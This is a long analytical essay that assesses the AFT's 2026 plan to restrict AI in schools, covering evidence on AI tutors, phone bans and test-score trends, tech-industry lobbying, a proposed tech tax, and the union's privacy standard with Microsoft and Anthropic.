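None of these studies shows that AI tutors harm children under 11 or comes close to showing that they are safe, so a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools is a precaution. That precaution is reasonable for ordinary chatbots, which have no proven benefit for young children and which older students often use to avoid work. It is harder to defend for a tutor that gives only hints. Weingarten's plan treats the two alike, although the difference between them was the main finding of the study in Turkey.

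The ban would also hinder research on young students. Weingarten wants an independent research consortium to study AI's effects on students, but the plan includes no exception that would let the consortium test an AI tutor with fourth graders. Without one, American elementary schools would have to rely on studies of older students or of children in other countries.

Better tools are the remedy with the most direct evidence, though they don't always work. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners toward different ways of using the same AI, for example by withholding answers or requiring them to take notes. In four, the steering raised later scores. In another, a tutor with built-in guidance taught programming students no more than plain ChatGPT did. In the last, students who received written advice on how to learn with AI pasted in fewer questions but did no better on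 the exam, which is discouraging for schools that hope a lesson on responsible use will be enough.

Designers can also restrict a tutor too much. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested 334 university students and found that those who could use an AI tutor throughout learned significantly more than those who first had to read alone. Always requiring pupils to struggle before they get help may therefore reduce how much they learn.

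The union's plan relies on supervision to keep older students from offloading their thinking to AI, but the Turkish experiment casts doubt on that approach. A teacher and another staff member were in the room for every AI session, and the GPT Base students still did worse on the exam. The adults made sure that nobody opened other websites, but they didn't stop students from asking the chatbot for answers. Weingarten's rule that educators must supervise AI use after elementary school would seem to permit such a lesson. In Nigeria, by contrast, each session covered a set topic from the English curriculum, began with a prompt from the teacher and ended with time for students to discuss what they had learned. To prevent offloading, someone probably has to plan what students do with the chatbot as well as watch them use it.

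Neither the elementary ban nor classroom supervision would do much about homework, where the Chinese study found the damage. Schools could count homework less toward grades, or have students do more of the important work in class and on paper. These changes would affect even a ninth grader with ChatGPT on her phone, who is mostly outside the plan's restrictions.

Teachers can also offload their thinking to AI, and the plan does not limit their use of it. "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching," a draft paper, reports an experiment that Sungu and colleagues ran in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high school students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers seemed to be using AI "as a replacement with very minimal interaction" when they prepared lessons and homework, and that the results were not good enough.

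## The argument from phones, screens and falling test scores

Few trials have tested AI on young children, and Weingarten relied partly on what had happened with older technology. She reasoned that children's attention and test scores had suffered after schools gave them laptops and let them carry phones, and that AI could make things worse. She traced her alarm to Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a rise in anxiety and depression among young people.

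### The conversation with Haidt

At the AFT's book club on August 24, 2025, Haidt described "a tragedy in two acts," according to AFT's *Fighting the addiction*. In the 1990s, frightened parents began to stop children from playing outdoors unsupervised. Then smartphones arrived, and by 2015 they were everywhere. He argued that children learn to plan, resist temptation and get along with others through play, which phones crowd out. He also blamed phones for test scores not recovering after the pandemic.

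Haidt proposed four rules: no smartphones before 14, no social media before 16, no phones at any time in the school day, and much more independence and free play. Weingarten was enthusiastic, telling members to take his evidence on play "to the bargaining table" and saying that separating children from their phones for the day would be "so helpful."

The union's account of the event does not mention classroom laptops or AI. In her June 2026 column for the AFT, Weingarten lists "AI chatbots" among the things that made her uneasy before the conversation, and writes that Haidt explained the effects of "all this tech." He may have discussed AI in a part of the session that the union left out. But his four rules would not affect a laptop that a teacher hands out for a lesson.

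Critics say Haidt confuses cause and effect, an objection raised on The Ezra Klein Show's *‘Our Kids Are the Least Flourishing Generation We Know Of’*. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones because they are unhappy. Haidt usually answers that experiments support the same conclusion as the correlations, and some do. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which people who gave up Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, and a study that found that Facebook's spread across US colleges worsened students' mental health and grades. Most of this research covers adults and college students, so it supports Haidt's claim about children only indirectly.

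### From phones to laptops to AI

A month before the book club, Weingarten told Sparks that the computer on a student's desk was different from the phone in a student's pocket. By May 2026 she was treating them as parts of one problem. Her argument in the speech runs roughly as follows:

1. Phones and social media make children anxious and distracted.
2. Test scores fell after schools adopted laptops and other classroom technology, so screens probably harm learning as well.
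3. AI is spreading through schools in the same way, and it can also do students' thinking for them.
4. Schools should restrict it now, without waiting for proof of harm.

The move from phones to laptops had already come up at a Senate hearing on January 15, 2026, where one speaker said, "It doesn't matter what the size of the screen is," according to *Should Schools Curtail the Use of Technology?* (Klein and Langreo, 2026). That is largely true of distraction. Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist whom Weingarten also cited, told Chalkbeat that if children can find a way to do something more fun on a Chromebook, "they will" (*A viral case against screens in schools is winning converts*, 2026). The speaker's claim is less true of social media, which a school can block on its own devices.

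On the day of the hearing, 17 education technology, library and nonprofit groups asked senators to distinguish classroom technology from recreational screen time, according to CoSN's *Leading Education Organizations Highlight Importance of Technology and Connectivity for Learning* (2026). Some of these groups have an obvious interest in that distinction, but Weingarten had made much the same one in July.

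Extending the argument from laptops to AI introduces a different kind of harm, cognitive offloading, in which students let a tool do their thinking. When a chatbot answers a child's homework question, the damage is the same on any size of screen, even with every game and notification blocked. Evidence that phones distract students is therefore weak evidence about the effects of offloading.

### Horvath's analysis of national test scores

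Weingarten's main evidence against classroom technology came from the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who runs an education consulting company and testified at the January hearing. The analysis she cited, which he later published in *When Correlation Repeats Across 50 States*, uses the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of reading and math given every two years to a sample of fourth and eighth graders.

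For each state, Horvath picked the year computers became central to schooling. He then lined up the states' scores by years before or after that date. Scores had generally been rising beforehand and fell afterward. He excluded the 2022 tests, which the pandemic disrupted most, and the most extreme data points from Florida and Texas, the earliest and latest adopters.

He put the shift at 1.45 points a year in fourth-grade math and 1.07 in fourth-grade reading, and at 1.81 and 1.16 in eighth grade. These numbers probably measure the change from the earlier upward trend, not the yearly loss, since eighth-grade math scores fell more slowly than 1.81 points a year. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a national decline in those scores of about 0.30 standard deviations between 2013 and 2024, or about one point a year.

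Horvath compares his method to research on seat belt laws. If states pass the same law in different years and deaths fall each time, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. That is a good method, but it works best when researchers compare states that have made a change with states that haven't yet, and Horvath reports no such comparison. If most states went digital within a few years of each other, anything that affected the whole country around that time, including smartphones, could produce the same curve. He also found that moving the adoption dates by a year or two made little difference. He counts this as a strength, but it also means that the decline isn't closely tied to the adoption dates, which the seat belt comparison depends on.

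A reader commenting on Horvath's article pointed out another problem with the dates. In the five states the reader checked, the key year was when testing went online, not when teaching did. For example, Horvath told Fortune (2026) that computers in Utah were "just peripheral" before the state introduced a computer-based test in 2014, which every school then needed the equipment to give. Schools that buy laptops for a test will probably use them for lessons too, but the analysis doesn't measure how long students spent on them or what they did. Horvath has also corrected his Senate testimony that he had tracked programs that give every student a device.

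Weingarten acknowledged in the speech that "correlation is not causation," but added that Horvath had cited research showing the same pattern across states, countries, grades, subjects and years. Horvath concedes that he has not shown causation "in the strictest sense," but argues that a correlation deserves more weight when it keeps recurring and when more exposure goes with worse results.

Repeated findings are less convincing if every comparison has the same flaw. In much of the international data, students who use computers more in class score lower, but schools in many countries may give struggling students more computer time. *The 2019 NAEP Data on Technology and Achievement Outcomes* (Bouygues, 2019), an earlier analysis with the same limitation, reports that fourth graders who used tablets in all or almost all their classes scored 14 points lower in reading than those who never did,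 though the results varied widely by grade, subject and type of use. Results were more favorable where researchers had a better comparison group. After Mooresville, North Carolina, introduced a laptop program in 2009, its math scores rose significantly compared with those of neighboring districts, while reading results were mixed, according to *Research Report* (Genota, 2018).

### Horvath's summary of other research

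Horvath also relies on a summary of more than 21,000 studies of educational technology, most of which did not involve modern AI. The average effect was about +0.29 standard deviations. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate, Horvath subtracted 0.42, which he takes to be the effect of ordinary classroom instruction, to get −0.13.

Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician at Northwestern University who calls herself a skeptic of educational technology, told Chalkbeat that this is the wrong approach. She said both groups of students in a careful study receive some instruction, so any effect above zero is a gain over ordinary teaching. She also doubted the underlying studies, many of them old or badly done, and worried about "garbage in, garbage out." Horvath accepted that his evidence on cause and effect has limits but argued that the companies bear the burden of proof. He said the evidence comes closer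 to proving harm than benefit.

Horvath's own table complicates the case for the May plan. "Intelligent tutoring systems," which adapt exercises and hints to each student, scored 0.10 above his demanding benchmark. Of the older technologies, they most resemble the AI tutors that Weingarten wants to remove from elementary schools. Horvath says these programs did well because they automate repetition in narrow subjects, and that they do little for deeper understanding. He may be right, but a third grader learning multiplication needs a lot of repetition.

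His argument for paper is more persuasive. In the research he summarizes, people understood a text slightly less well on a screen than on paper, by 0.16 standard deviations, and learned less from typed notes than from handwritten ones, by 0.21 standard deviations. These studies compared the two directly, so he did not need to subtract anything. Researchers still argue about the findings, but the results give schools a decent reason to buy books and notebooks.

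### Other explanations for the decline

American test scores rose for a long time before they fell. The average fourth grader in 2013 could do the math that a sixth grader could do in 1990, according to Michigan Public's *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026). Burland and colleagues calculate that eighth graders' scores were already falling before the pandemic, by 0.016 standard deviations a year in reading and 0.010 in math. Reading scores fell about as much in the years before the pandemic as during it.

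Two weeks before Weingarten's speech, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth published a new edition of the Education Scorecard, a large study of test results. Weingarten said it "identifies the same correlation" as Horvath's work, which was mistaken, or at least a stretch. According to Mahnken (2026), in *Anatomy of a ‘Learning Recession’*, the researchers dated the decline to 2013 but focused on two other possible causes, the spread of social media and the retreat from test-based accountability, and acknowledged that they lacked firm causal evidence for either. A shorter version of Weingarten's argument in the union's magazine, AFT's *Where We Stand*, includes the warning about correlation but omits the claim about the Scorecard.

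The No Child Left Behind law had threatened schools with penalties, including closure, if scores did not rise. The Obama administration began exempting states from those penalties, and 38 were exempt in the 2012–13 school year. Congress later replaced the law with a milder one. In the same speech, Weingarten called the replacement "a good first step" and asked for less reliance on standardized tests. If weaker accountability caused much of the decline in scores, relying less on tests could make it worse.

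None of the explanations fits all the facts. Scores also fell in early grades, where few children use social media, although young children's general screen time has grown. Accountability had helped math more than reading, yet reading has declined more persistently. Scores fell in many other countries too, which a change in American law can't explain. Thomas Kane, one of the Scorecard's creators, told Chalkbeat, "We don't have a definitive answer" (*Tom Kane has tracked years of U.S. test scores*, 2026).

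Chatbots can be ruled out as the original cause, since the decline began about nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What happened when schools banned phones

Phone bans offer a better test than national trends because researchers can compare schools that adopted them with similar schools that did not. Counts of states with restrictions vary with the definition. Education Week counted at least 38, Weingarten said 31 had banned phones during the school day, and K-12 Dive reported that 22 states and the District of Columbia had bans covering the whole day in early May. By November, Kraft (2026), in *Cell Phone Bans and The Anxious Generation Revisited*, counted 46 states with some restriction. He gave much of the credit to Haidt's book, which he called a "polemic."

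*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025), the first major American study, covered one large urban district in Florida. It compared schools where students had used phones heavily before the 2023 ban with schools where they had used them less. Scores improved in the second year. On the spring test, heavy-use schools gained 1.1 percentile points more than the others, according to Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025). Unexcused absences also fell, which may explain a large part of the gain.

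The national studies found smaller effects. Allcott and colleagues examined schools that made students lock their phones in magnetic pouches for the day. Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%, but average test scores barely changed over three years. The researchers could rule out an average gain larger than about 0.008 standard deviations. Scores rose by 0.024 standard deviations in high schools and fell by about half that much in middle schools.

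In November 2026, Burland and colleagues published a study of 3.3 million students in 4,600 schools that used individual students' scores instead of school averages. Pouches raised achievement growth by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, which would move a mid-ranked student up less than half a percentile point. The researchers equate this gain to one or two extra weeks of teaching and to about half the annual decline in scores before the pandemic. The pouches also seemed to reduce the share of students with very large losses in reading, but students who started the year with low scores gained no more than others.

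Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, objected that even an effect ten times as large would normally count as small. Kane, who helped lead the study, answered that a pouch costs about $25, while tutoring can cost thousands of dollars per student. He has a point about value for money, and if small yearly gains last and add up, ten years of them would recover about a third of the decline since 2013. That accumulation is doubtful, though, because Allcott and colleagues found none in three years.

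Critics who cite Horvath's benchmark against classroom software would have trouble defending phone bans by the same standard. Horvath takes his figure of 0.42 from the education researcher John Hattie, who recommends looking for effects of 0.40. Ferguson (2026), in *Yet Another Study Finds No Reliable Effect of Banning Cellphones*, gives Hattie's recommendation as one reason to dismiss a trial with 16,000 university students, which found a gain of 0.073. If schools should reject classroom software for falling short of Hattie's figure, they should also reject phone bans, which fall much further short.

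Weingarten also judged phone bans by measures other than test scores. In her July 2025 interview with Sparks, she predicted a "very bumpy" first six months for New York's ban and said she would look first for better attention, happier students, higher attendance and fewer disciplinary problems. The pouch study partly supports her predictions. Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year, but the effect then faded. Students' well-being fell at first but was higher than before by the second year after adoption. Attendance and students' own reports of their attention in class did not improve. In her speech, Weingarten described noisy lunchrooms and more engaged students. The study gives more support to her account of the lunchrooms, because well-being improved and reported attention did not.

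None of these studies tests Haidt's whole thesis, because students get their phones back after school and can still come to class tired from scrolling until midnight.

### Whether the phone evidence applies to classroom AI

The phone studies are weak evidence for restricting supervised AI in class. A phone belongs to the student, carries messages from friends all day, and runs apps that companies design to hold attention. A school chooses its AI tutor, can limit it to one subject, and can put it away when the lesson ends. Trials of AI tutors have found both gains and losses, and they are a much better guide to the effects of these tools than a study of phone pouches.

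Distraction could still be a problem with AI tutors. Allcott and colleagues note that students without phones may turn to videos or social media on their laptops, which could be one reason the bans have had so little effect on test scores. Students using a tutor in a browser could do the same. But this is a reason to restrict what students can open on their laptops, and it applies equally to an online textbook without AI.

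The evidence fits some parts of the May plan better than others. Companion chatbots most resemble social media, since children use them for company, alone and often at home. Haidt's argument about lost play gives some support for keeping screens away from six-year-olds, although the phone-ban studies mostly concern older students. The evidence is least relevant to a fourth grader who spends 20 minutes on fractions with an AI tutor while a teacher walks around the room.

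Weingarten's better argument from phones is that adults let social media companies reach a generation of children before anyone knew the effects, and that schools shouldn't let AI companies do the same. This argument holds even if phone bans don't raise test scores. It supports Horvath's recommendation that federally funded educational technology be shown to work in independent, repeated trials before schools adopt it widely. Under that rule, however, a fourth-grade classroom could use an AI tutor that passed the trials, while Weingarten's plan has no provision for allowing it.

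## The argument that technology companies have too much influence

In her May 2026 speech, Weingarten argued that schools came to depend on technology because companies sold it to them before anyone had studied it and the industry's influence kept legislatures from stepping in. She said the Trump administration would not step in either.

Parts of this argument predate the union's partnership with AI companies. In September 2023, after a Senate forum on AI, the AFT urged Congress not to leave oversight to the companies that created the technology. Less than two years later, it announced an academy with money from three AI companies. Distrust of the industry therefore can't fully explain why Weingarten called for restrictions in 2026, though it helps explain why she wanted binding rules.

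### An "experiment on kids"

The claim that schools bought technology first and tested it later is mostly right. Weingarten said that many school systems now give every student a device, some from age five, and that the global education technology market was worth an estimated $187 billion in 2025. Those figures show how much technology schools use, but not whether anyone had tested it. The study Eroh cited is better support, because it found evidence of any impact for only one in five education tools.

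Most districts introduced classroom computers without keeping a comparison group or measuring the results, so "experiment" is a loose description of what they did. That is why Horvath had to try to work out the effects years later from state test scores.

Still, some of the haste had a good reason, since students without laptops in 2020 often had no lessons. Schools also adopt textbooks and teaching methods without trials, probably including many of the class projects Weingarten wants more of. Software carries extra risks, though, because it can collect data about children and a company can change it for millions of them overnight. The AFT also took part in the experiment when it gave grants for AI projects in schools in 2024.

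### Money and legislatures

Weingarten told Sparks that she wanted the technology industry "to not have this overwhelming influence that basically stops legislatures" from protecting children. In the speech she pointed to technology leaders who were paying for President Trump's new ballroom, his presidential library and political committees. She called these payments "clues" to why the administration had done so little. The list of ballroom donors that the White House released in October 2025 includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft is also the Academy's largest funder.

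The industry spends heavily on politics. Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying in 2025. Leading the Future, a super PAC that can raise unlimited sums for election advertising, said it raised $125 million that year to oppose candidates who favor strict AI laws and support those who don't. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. In June 2026 he lost a congressional primary that centered on AI safety, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026).

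One defeat can't show that the money decided the race, and companies in the industry don't all want the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, won a seat in Congress that November. His campaign had promised "common sense" limits on AI, and he was soon urging "very strong action" (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). The AFT also lobbies and campaigns for candidates, so it objects to the scale and aims of the industry's spending, not to political spending itself.

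Weingarten's claim about legislatures fits Congress much better than the states. In mid-September 2026, Congress had "yet to agree on meaningful safeguards," according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). But most states had already restricted phones in schools, and New York passed its chatbot law in October. The industry also lost its most important vote of 2025 in Congress, when the Senate removed a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws.

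Industry pressure also does not fully explain Congress's failure to act. By September 2026, some AI chief executives were publicly asking for regulation while the president and Congress were in no hurry to provide it, according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A company risks little by calling for rules in general, and it can still lobby against any particular rule. McQue's reporting on companies that sought exemptions from state chatbot laws suggests that some of them did both.

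The AFT opposed one of the main attempts at a federal AI law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the bill in 2026 to create a national framework that would override state AI laws. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, answered "Hard no" and called the bill "a giveaway to the AI industry." In a letter that the Economic Policy Institute published, the AFT and other groups asked Congress for a strong framework but warned against a "static, insufficient" one.

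This position is consistent, because a weak federal law that blocks state laws could protect children less than no federal law would. But it means the union objected both to Congress's failure to pass a law and to what Congress might pass.

### What the Trump administration did

In *The Race Around AI*, Weingarten accused the administration of giving large technology companies "carte blanche" while trying to restrict state safeguards. In her June column for the AFT, she wrote that hoping for the administration's help was "like waiting for Godot."

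In April 2025 Trump signed an order to promote AI education from kindergarten up, and that July the Education Department told schools they could spend federal grants on AI tutoring and teaching materials. Weingarten called the administration's approach "laissez-faire," which understates her own case, because the federal government was encouraging the classroom use that she later wanted to limit.

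The AFT overstated its case when it wrote, after an April 2026 event on Capitol Hill, that the administration had blocked states from imposing their own AI rules. Trump had tried to deter states with a December 2025 executive order that threatened to sue them and withhold grants, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, and states kept passing new ones. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and on states' own purchase and use of AI. Those exceptions would cover much of what the May plan asks states to do, but they applied only to the proposed law, not to the threatened lawsuits and loss of grants.

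There were other exceptions to federal inaction. In May 2025 Trump signed a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Weingarten acknowledged in the speech that some of Trump's officials, such as the acting surgeon general, had warned about children's screen time. But neither the law nor the warnings required a company to show that a product was safe or useful before selling it to a school. In September 2026, as AI executives called for a slowdown, Trump still wanted to speed up, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026).

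Weingarten's premise about the administration therefore holds up fairly well. It is the main reason she gave for making private agreements with companies, though she never considered them a full substitute for law. At the April event, she asked why unions should have to deal with a national problem "contract by contract."

### Research that companies don't pay for

Weingarten argued that it makes no sense for 50 states and 13,000 districts each to work out how much screen time suits a six-year-old. She wanted a national research consortium, independent of politics and industry, to study this and other questions about teaching, with screens, technology and AI as its top priorities. She also argued that the industries that make a product should not pay for research on it.

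She suggested that the consortium could be a new body that pools public and charitable money, or the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, working "as President George W. Bush originally conceived" and giving contracts to outside researchers. The second option would depend on an administration she accused of having "decimated" the institute. In 2025 the administration canceled roughly $900 million of the institute's contracts and laid off most of its staff. She also said the administration was refusing to distribute $289 million that Congress had approved for education research.

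A new body would be easier to protect from the White House but harder to keep free of technology money. Some of the largest education charities, including the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, got their money from technology fortunes. Weingarten did not say whether her rule would exclude them. The AFT itself took money from the Gates Foundation and later gave it up.

Independent researchers would also need the companies' cooperation. The study of ALEKS, the online math program, depended on years of student records that only its publisher held. A company that isn't allowed to pay for a study could still withhold its data or change the product halfway through. Districts could prevent some of this by making access for researchers a condition of buying software, but Weingarten didn't propose that in the speech.

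Even so, her rule would probably improve the evidence. Google's own trial in Sierra Leone was well designed, but a school deciding whether to buy a Google product would reasonably want someone else to repeat it.

### Who owns teachers' work

Weingarten also wanted Congress to update intellectual property law to protect "human-generated work," and she wanted employers to protect their workers' rights when they sign contracts with AI companies. She did not say what the new law should forbid or whether authors should get payment, a veto or both.

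The part about employers may matter more to schoolteachers. Under US copyright law, an employer usually owns what its employees create as part of their jobs, so a district may own a teacher's lesson plans. A law that stopped AI companies from copying those plans without permission could still let the district grant that permission, though a union contract could give teachers a say in the decision.

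Some critics thought this demand was inconsistent with the partnership. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Cherkin and Champney argued that no one can use AI ethically because the models "are built on plagiarized work," and that Weingarten, as an educator, should know this. Courts have not given so simple an answer, but the concern has some basis. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

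### The tech tax

The tenth point of the plan is a tax "on Big Tech's earnings and on some business operations." Weingarten cited an estimate that AI eliminates 16,000 jobs each month, and asked who would pay for those losses, retirees' rising energy bills, pollution and water shortages. She wanted the companies to pay because their owners were growing rich while other people bore the costs.

Weingarten left most of the tax undefined. Her speech contains no rate, minimum company size or definition of "Big Tech." On the day, Sparks couldn't tell whether the tax would apply only to companies that develop AI. Weingarten also suggested that it could fall on earnings, some operations, hardware or data processing. By contrast, France's 2019 tax on digital companies set a 3% rate and exempted those with less than €750 million in annual worldwide revenue from the taxed services.

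Who pays would depend on what is taxed. A profitable company such as Microsoft would owe a tax on earnings, but an AI company that is still losing money would owe nothing, however many jobs its products replaced. Both would owe a tax on hardware or data processing, but so might a hospital with its own servers. Companies could also pass some of the cost on to customers, including schools.

It is also unclear who would receive the money. Sparks said it would go toward AI-related job disruption, whereas Weingarten called it compensation for the country in her June column. At 16,000 lost jobs a month, paying each worker $20,000 would cost about $3.8 billion a year, a small amount next to the largest technology companies' profits. Also covering higher energy bills and environmental damage could cost far more, but Weingarten did not estimate how much.

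Weingarten could be wrong about how digital tutors affect children's learning and still be right that companies should pay some kind of tax to help the workers their products displace. But the tax would do little to protect young students unless lawmakers set aside some of the money for schools or research, and she didn't propose a share for either.

### Company money in the union's own academy

The AFT rejects company money for research but accepts it to train teachers. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a far-left attack on the union's leadership, objects that the AFT signed even its safety standard with a company that funds its academy.

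Weingarten has answered that the companies kept their promise not to influence the courses, and that the union can't improve AI from the outside. "If we want it to be better, we have to engage," she told union members in a discussion of AI's future (Education Week, 2025). In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* on December 1, 2026, she again defended working with companies that accept "real, binding safeguards" and called the Academy "independent" and "educator-led" (Weingarten, 2026).

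The union can reasonably want stricter rules for research than for training. Thousands of schools may rely on a study of an AI tutor when deciding whether to buy it, so a biased result does great damage. The bias may also be hard to detect. A training session doesn't test whether a product works, and teachers can see for themselves if it turns into a sales pitch.

But funders can influence training too. For example, they can make chatbots seem a normal part of a teacher's work before anyone knows whether they improve it. In the same December article, Weingarten wrote that "Voluntary corporate assurances are not enough" and that commitments must be binding and independently verified. By that standard, her word that the companies kept their promises isn't enough either. The AFT could answer much of the objection by publishing its funding contracts and paying an outside evaluator to review the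 courses.

Brockman's political donations make the arrangement more awkward because the union was taking OpenAI's money while the company's president helped pay for a campaign against the kind of legislators the union needs. He donated his own money, and nothing suggests that the donations affected the Academy.

### September 2026

On September 15, Weingarten extended her argument beyond schools in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. She asked for an immediate investigation of the AI industry's "debt-laden expansion," which she called an existential threat to members' retirement security, according to the AFT (2026).

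Many AFT members have public pensions, which invest heavily in stocks and bonds, so a crash in AI shares or debt could hurt them even if they never use a chatbot. Senators had raised the alarm earlier, in a January letter to Bessent posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They put expected spending on data centers at nearly $3 trillion, of which the companies would have to raise about $1.6 trillion from outside sources. By July, Treasury staff had also drafted a report on the dangers of an AI bubble, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026).

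In October, Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks, though he was not replying to the union (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A bust could also threaten the Academy, which depends on five-year pledges from two companies at the center of the boom.

On the day she sent the letter, Weingarten spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organized the event, and several hundred people attended. Other speakers included Bores and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI development, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, wanted the president to slow AI by executive action.

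Weingarten's message was more partisan and less drastic. She told Curi beforehand that elected officials should "make safety as important as innovation" and that she hoped Democrats would say so in the midterm elections and then act on it. She cited the union's new agreement with Microsoft as an example of what others could do while Congress did nothing.

Weingarten was dealing with both AI companies and their opponents months before she announced the May plan. The AFT had already signed the institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as had Bannon, according to The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. One of the declaration's principles is that AI companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them." In March 2026, OpenAI posted *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* on its forum, a conversation with Weingarten that also featured the company's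 vice president for global policy.

Five days after the Assembly, Weingarten published a column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). She wrote that warnings about AI agents dominating or extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. By December she wanted an immediate pause on the most advanced AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, until there are enforceable, independently verified safeguards. She also wanted a ban on "recursive self-improvement," in which AI systems improve their own abilities in ways that could escape human control.

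These demands and the May plan both assume that companies should not decide for themselves how much risk other people must take. But the demands provide little support for the plan's classroom rules. The danger of an AI system escaping control is no reason to take an AI reading tutor away from a fourth grader, and doing so wouldn't slow the development of more powerful systems. A pause would slow that development, and it would fall most heavily on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had helped pay for the Academy.

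## The privacy and safety agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

The union had been asking AI companies for privacy commitments since the summer of 2025, before Weingarten presented the ten-point plan in May 2026. The Academy had drawn up "gold standards" for privacy, safety and data security that it expected companies to meet before they worked in schools. Weingarten told Sparks that the Academy's funders had been slow to accept the standards fully because they would have to change their products. She did not say which changes the companies objected to.

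Anthropic was the first company to publicly associate itself with the standards. In July it launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its chatbot for US schoolteachers who can verify their jobs. According to Education Week, the company said it would not train its models on the data and that it protected student information as required by FERPA, the student-records law. Anthropic had signed nothing with the union, but Weingarten publicly supported the launch, saying the union was working with the company on "a Gold Standard that sets out industry best practices," according to EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers*.

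A National Education Policy Center commentary mocked her for endorsing the product instead of opposing it. It objected that Anthropic was encouraging teachers to upload "student rosters, diagnostic data, and attendance."

This worry had some basis. In August, Anthropic clarified that teachers who uploaded student work without their district's approval might still violate FERPA, because the work could identify students (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). A teacher who signs up alone can't give her school the control over student records that FERPA requires. On August 28, Anthropic launched a version in which the school or district holds the privacy agreement (Anthropic, *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*).

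Microsoft signed first. Weingarten and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed the National AI Safety and Privacy Standard on September 7 and announced it two days later, after what the AFT called "months of intense negotiations."

### Who is bound, and how a district joins

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a contract between the Academy and an AI company. Weingarten signed for the Academy, and no school district is a party. The company is obligated to follow the Standard's ten principles for a district only once that district has "opted in."

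A district opts in by asking the company, which must have a simple process ready within 90 days of signing and then work "diligently" to add the terms to the district's agreement. The terms can go into an existing privacy agreement or license, and their wording can differ if the protection is at least as strong. Microsoft started its process on November 1, about five weeks before the 90-day deadline. Districts don't have to renegotiate or renew their contracts, according to Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*.

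Smith, however, said the protections would take effect automatically on November 1 for every district Microsoft works with, according to *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026). The contract doesn't require this, and Microsoft promises only that districts "can add" the protections in its fact sheet. A district that relied on Smith's statement might discover during a dispute that it had no right to enforce them.

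The agreement lasts two years, until September 2028 for Microsoft, and both sides must agree in writing to renew it. A company can leave early with 60 days' notice. The bans on selling school data and training on it are permanent, so they would still apply to data a company had collected before leaving.

### What happens when a company breaks the terms

A district that has opted in can treat a violation like any other breach of contract. If the violation is serious and the company fails to fix it, the district can end the agreement and seek damages. But these remedies come from the district's own agreement, so any cap on damages in it could still apply. Anthropic's data agreement for schools, for instance, refers to a "limitation of liability" in the main contract. Mulgrew was right that districts can seek damages, but they may not recover much.

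The Academy has to go through more steps. It must first discuss the problem with the company and allow a reasonable time for repairs, and it can't remove a company just because repairs are unfinished if the company is working on them diligently. If they disagree, senior representatives must meet. The Academy or the AFT can remove the company from the Standard and say so publicly only after these steps, and they must usually give the company five business days to comment on the statement. But in an emergency, the Academy or a district can go straight to court for an order to stop continuing harm.

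The Standard sets no fines, so the Academy would have to enforce it mainly through bad publicity. That would mean publicly criticizing its own funders, including Microsoft, which pledged more than half of the Academy's money. Districts don't have this conflict of interest and can act without the Academy's permission. Parents are not parties to any of the contracts.

### The ten principles

The table gives the main duty under each principle and an important limit on it.

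| Principle | What the company must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
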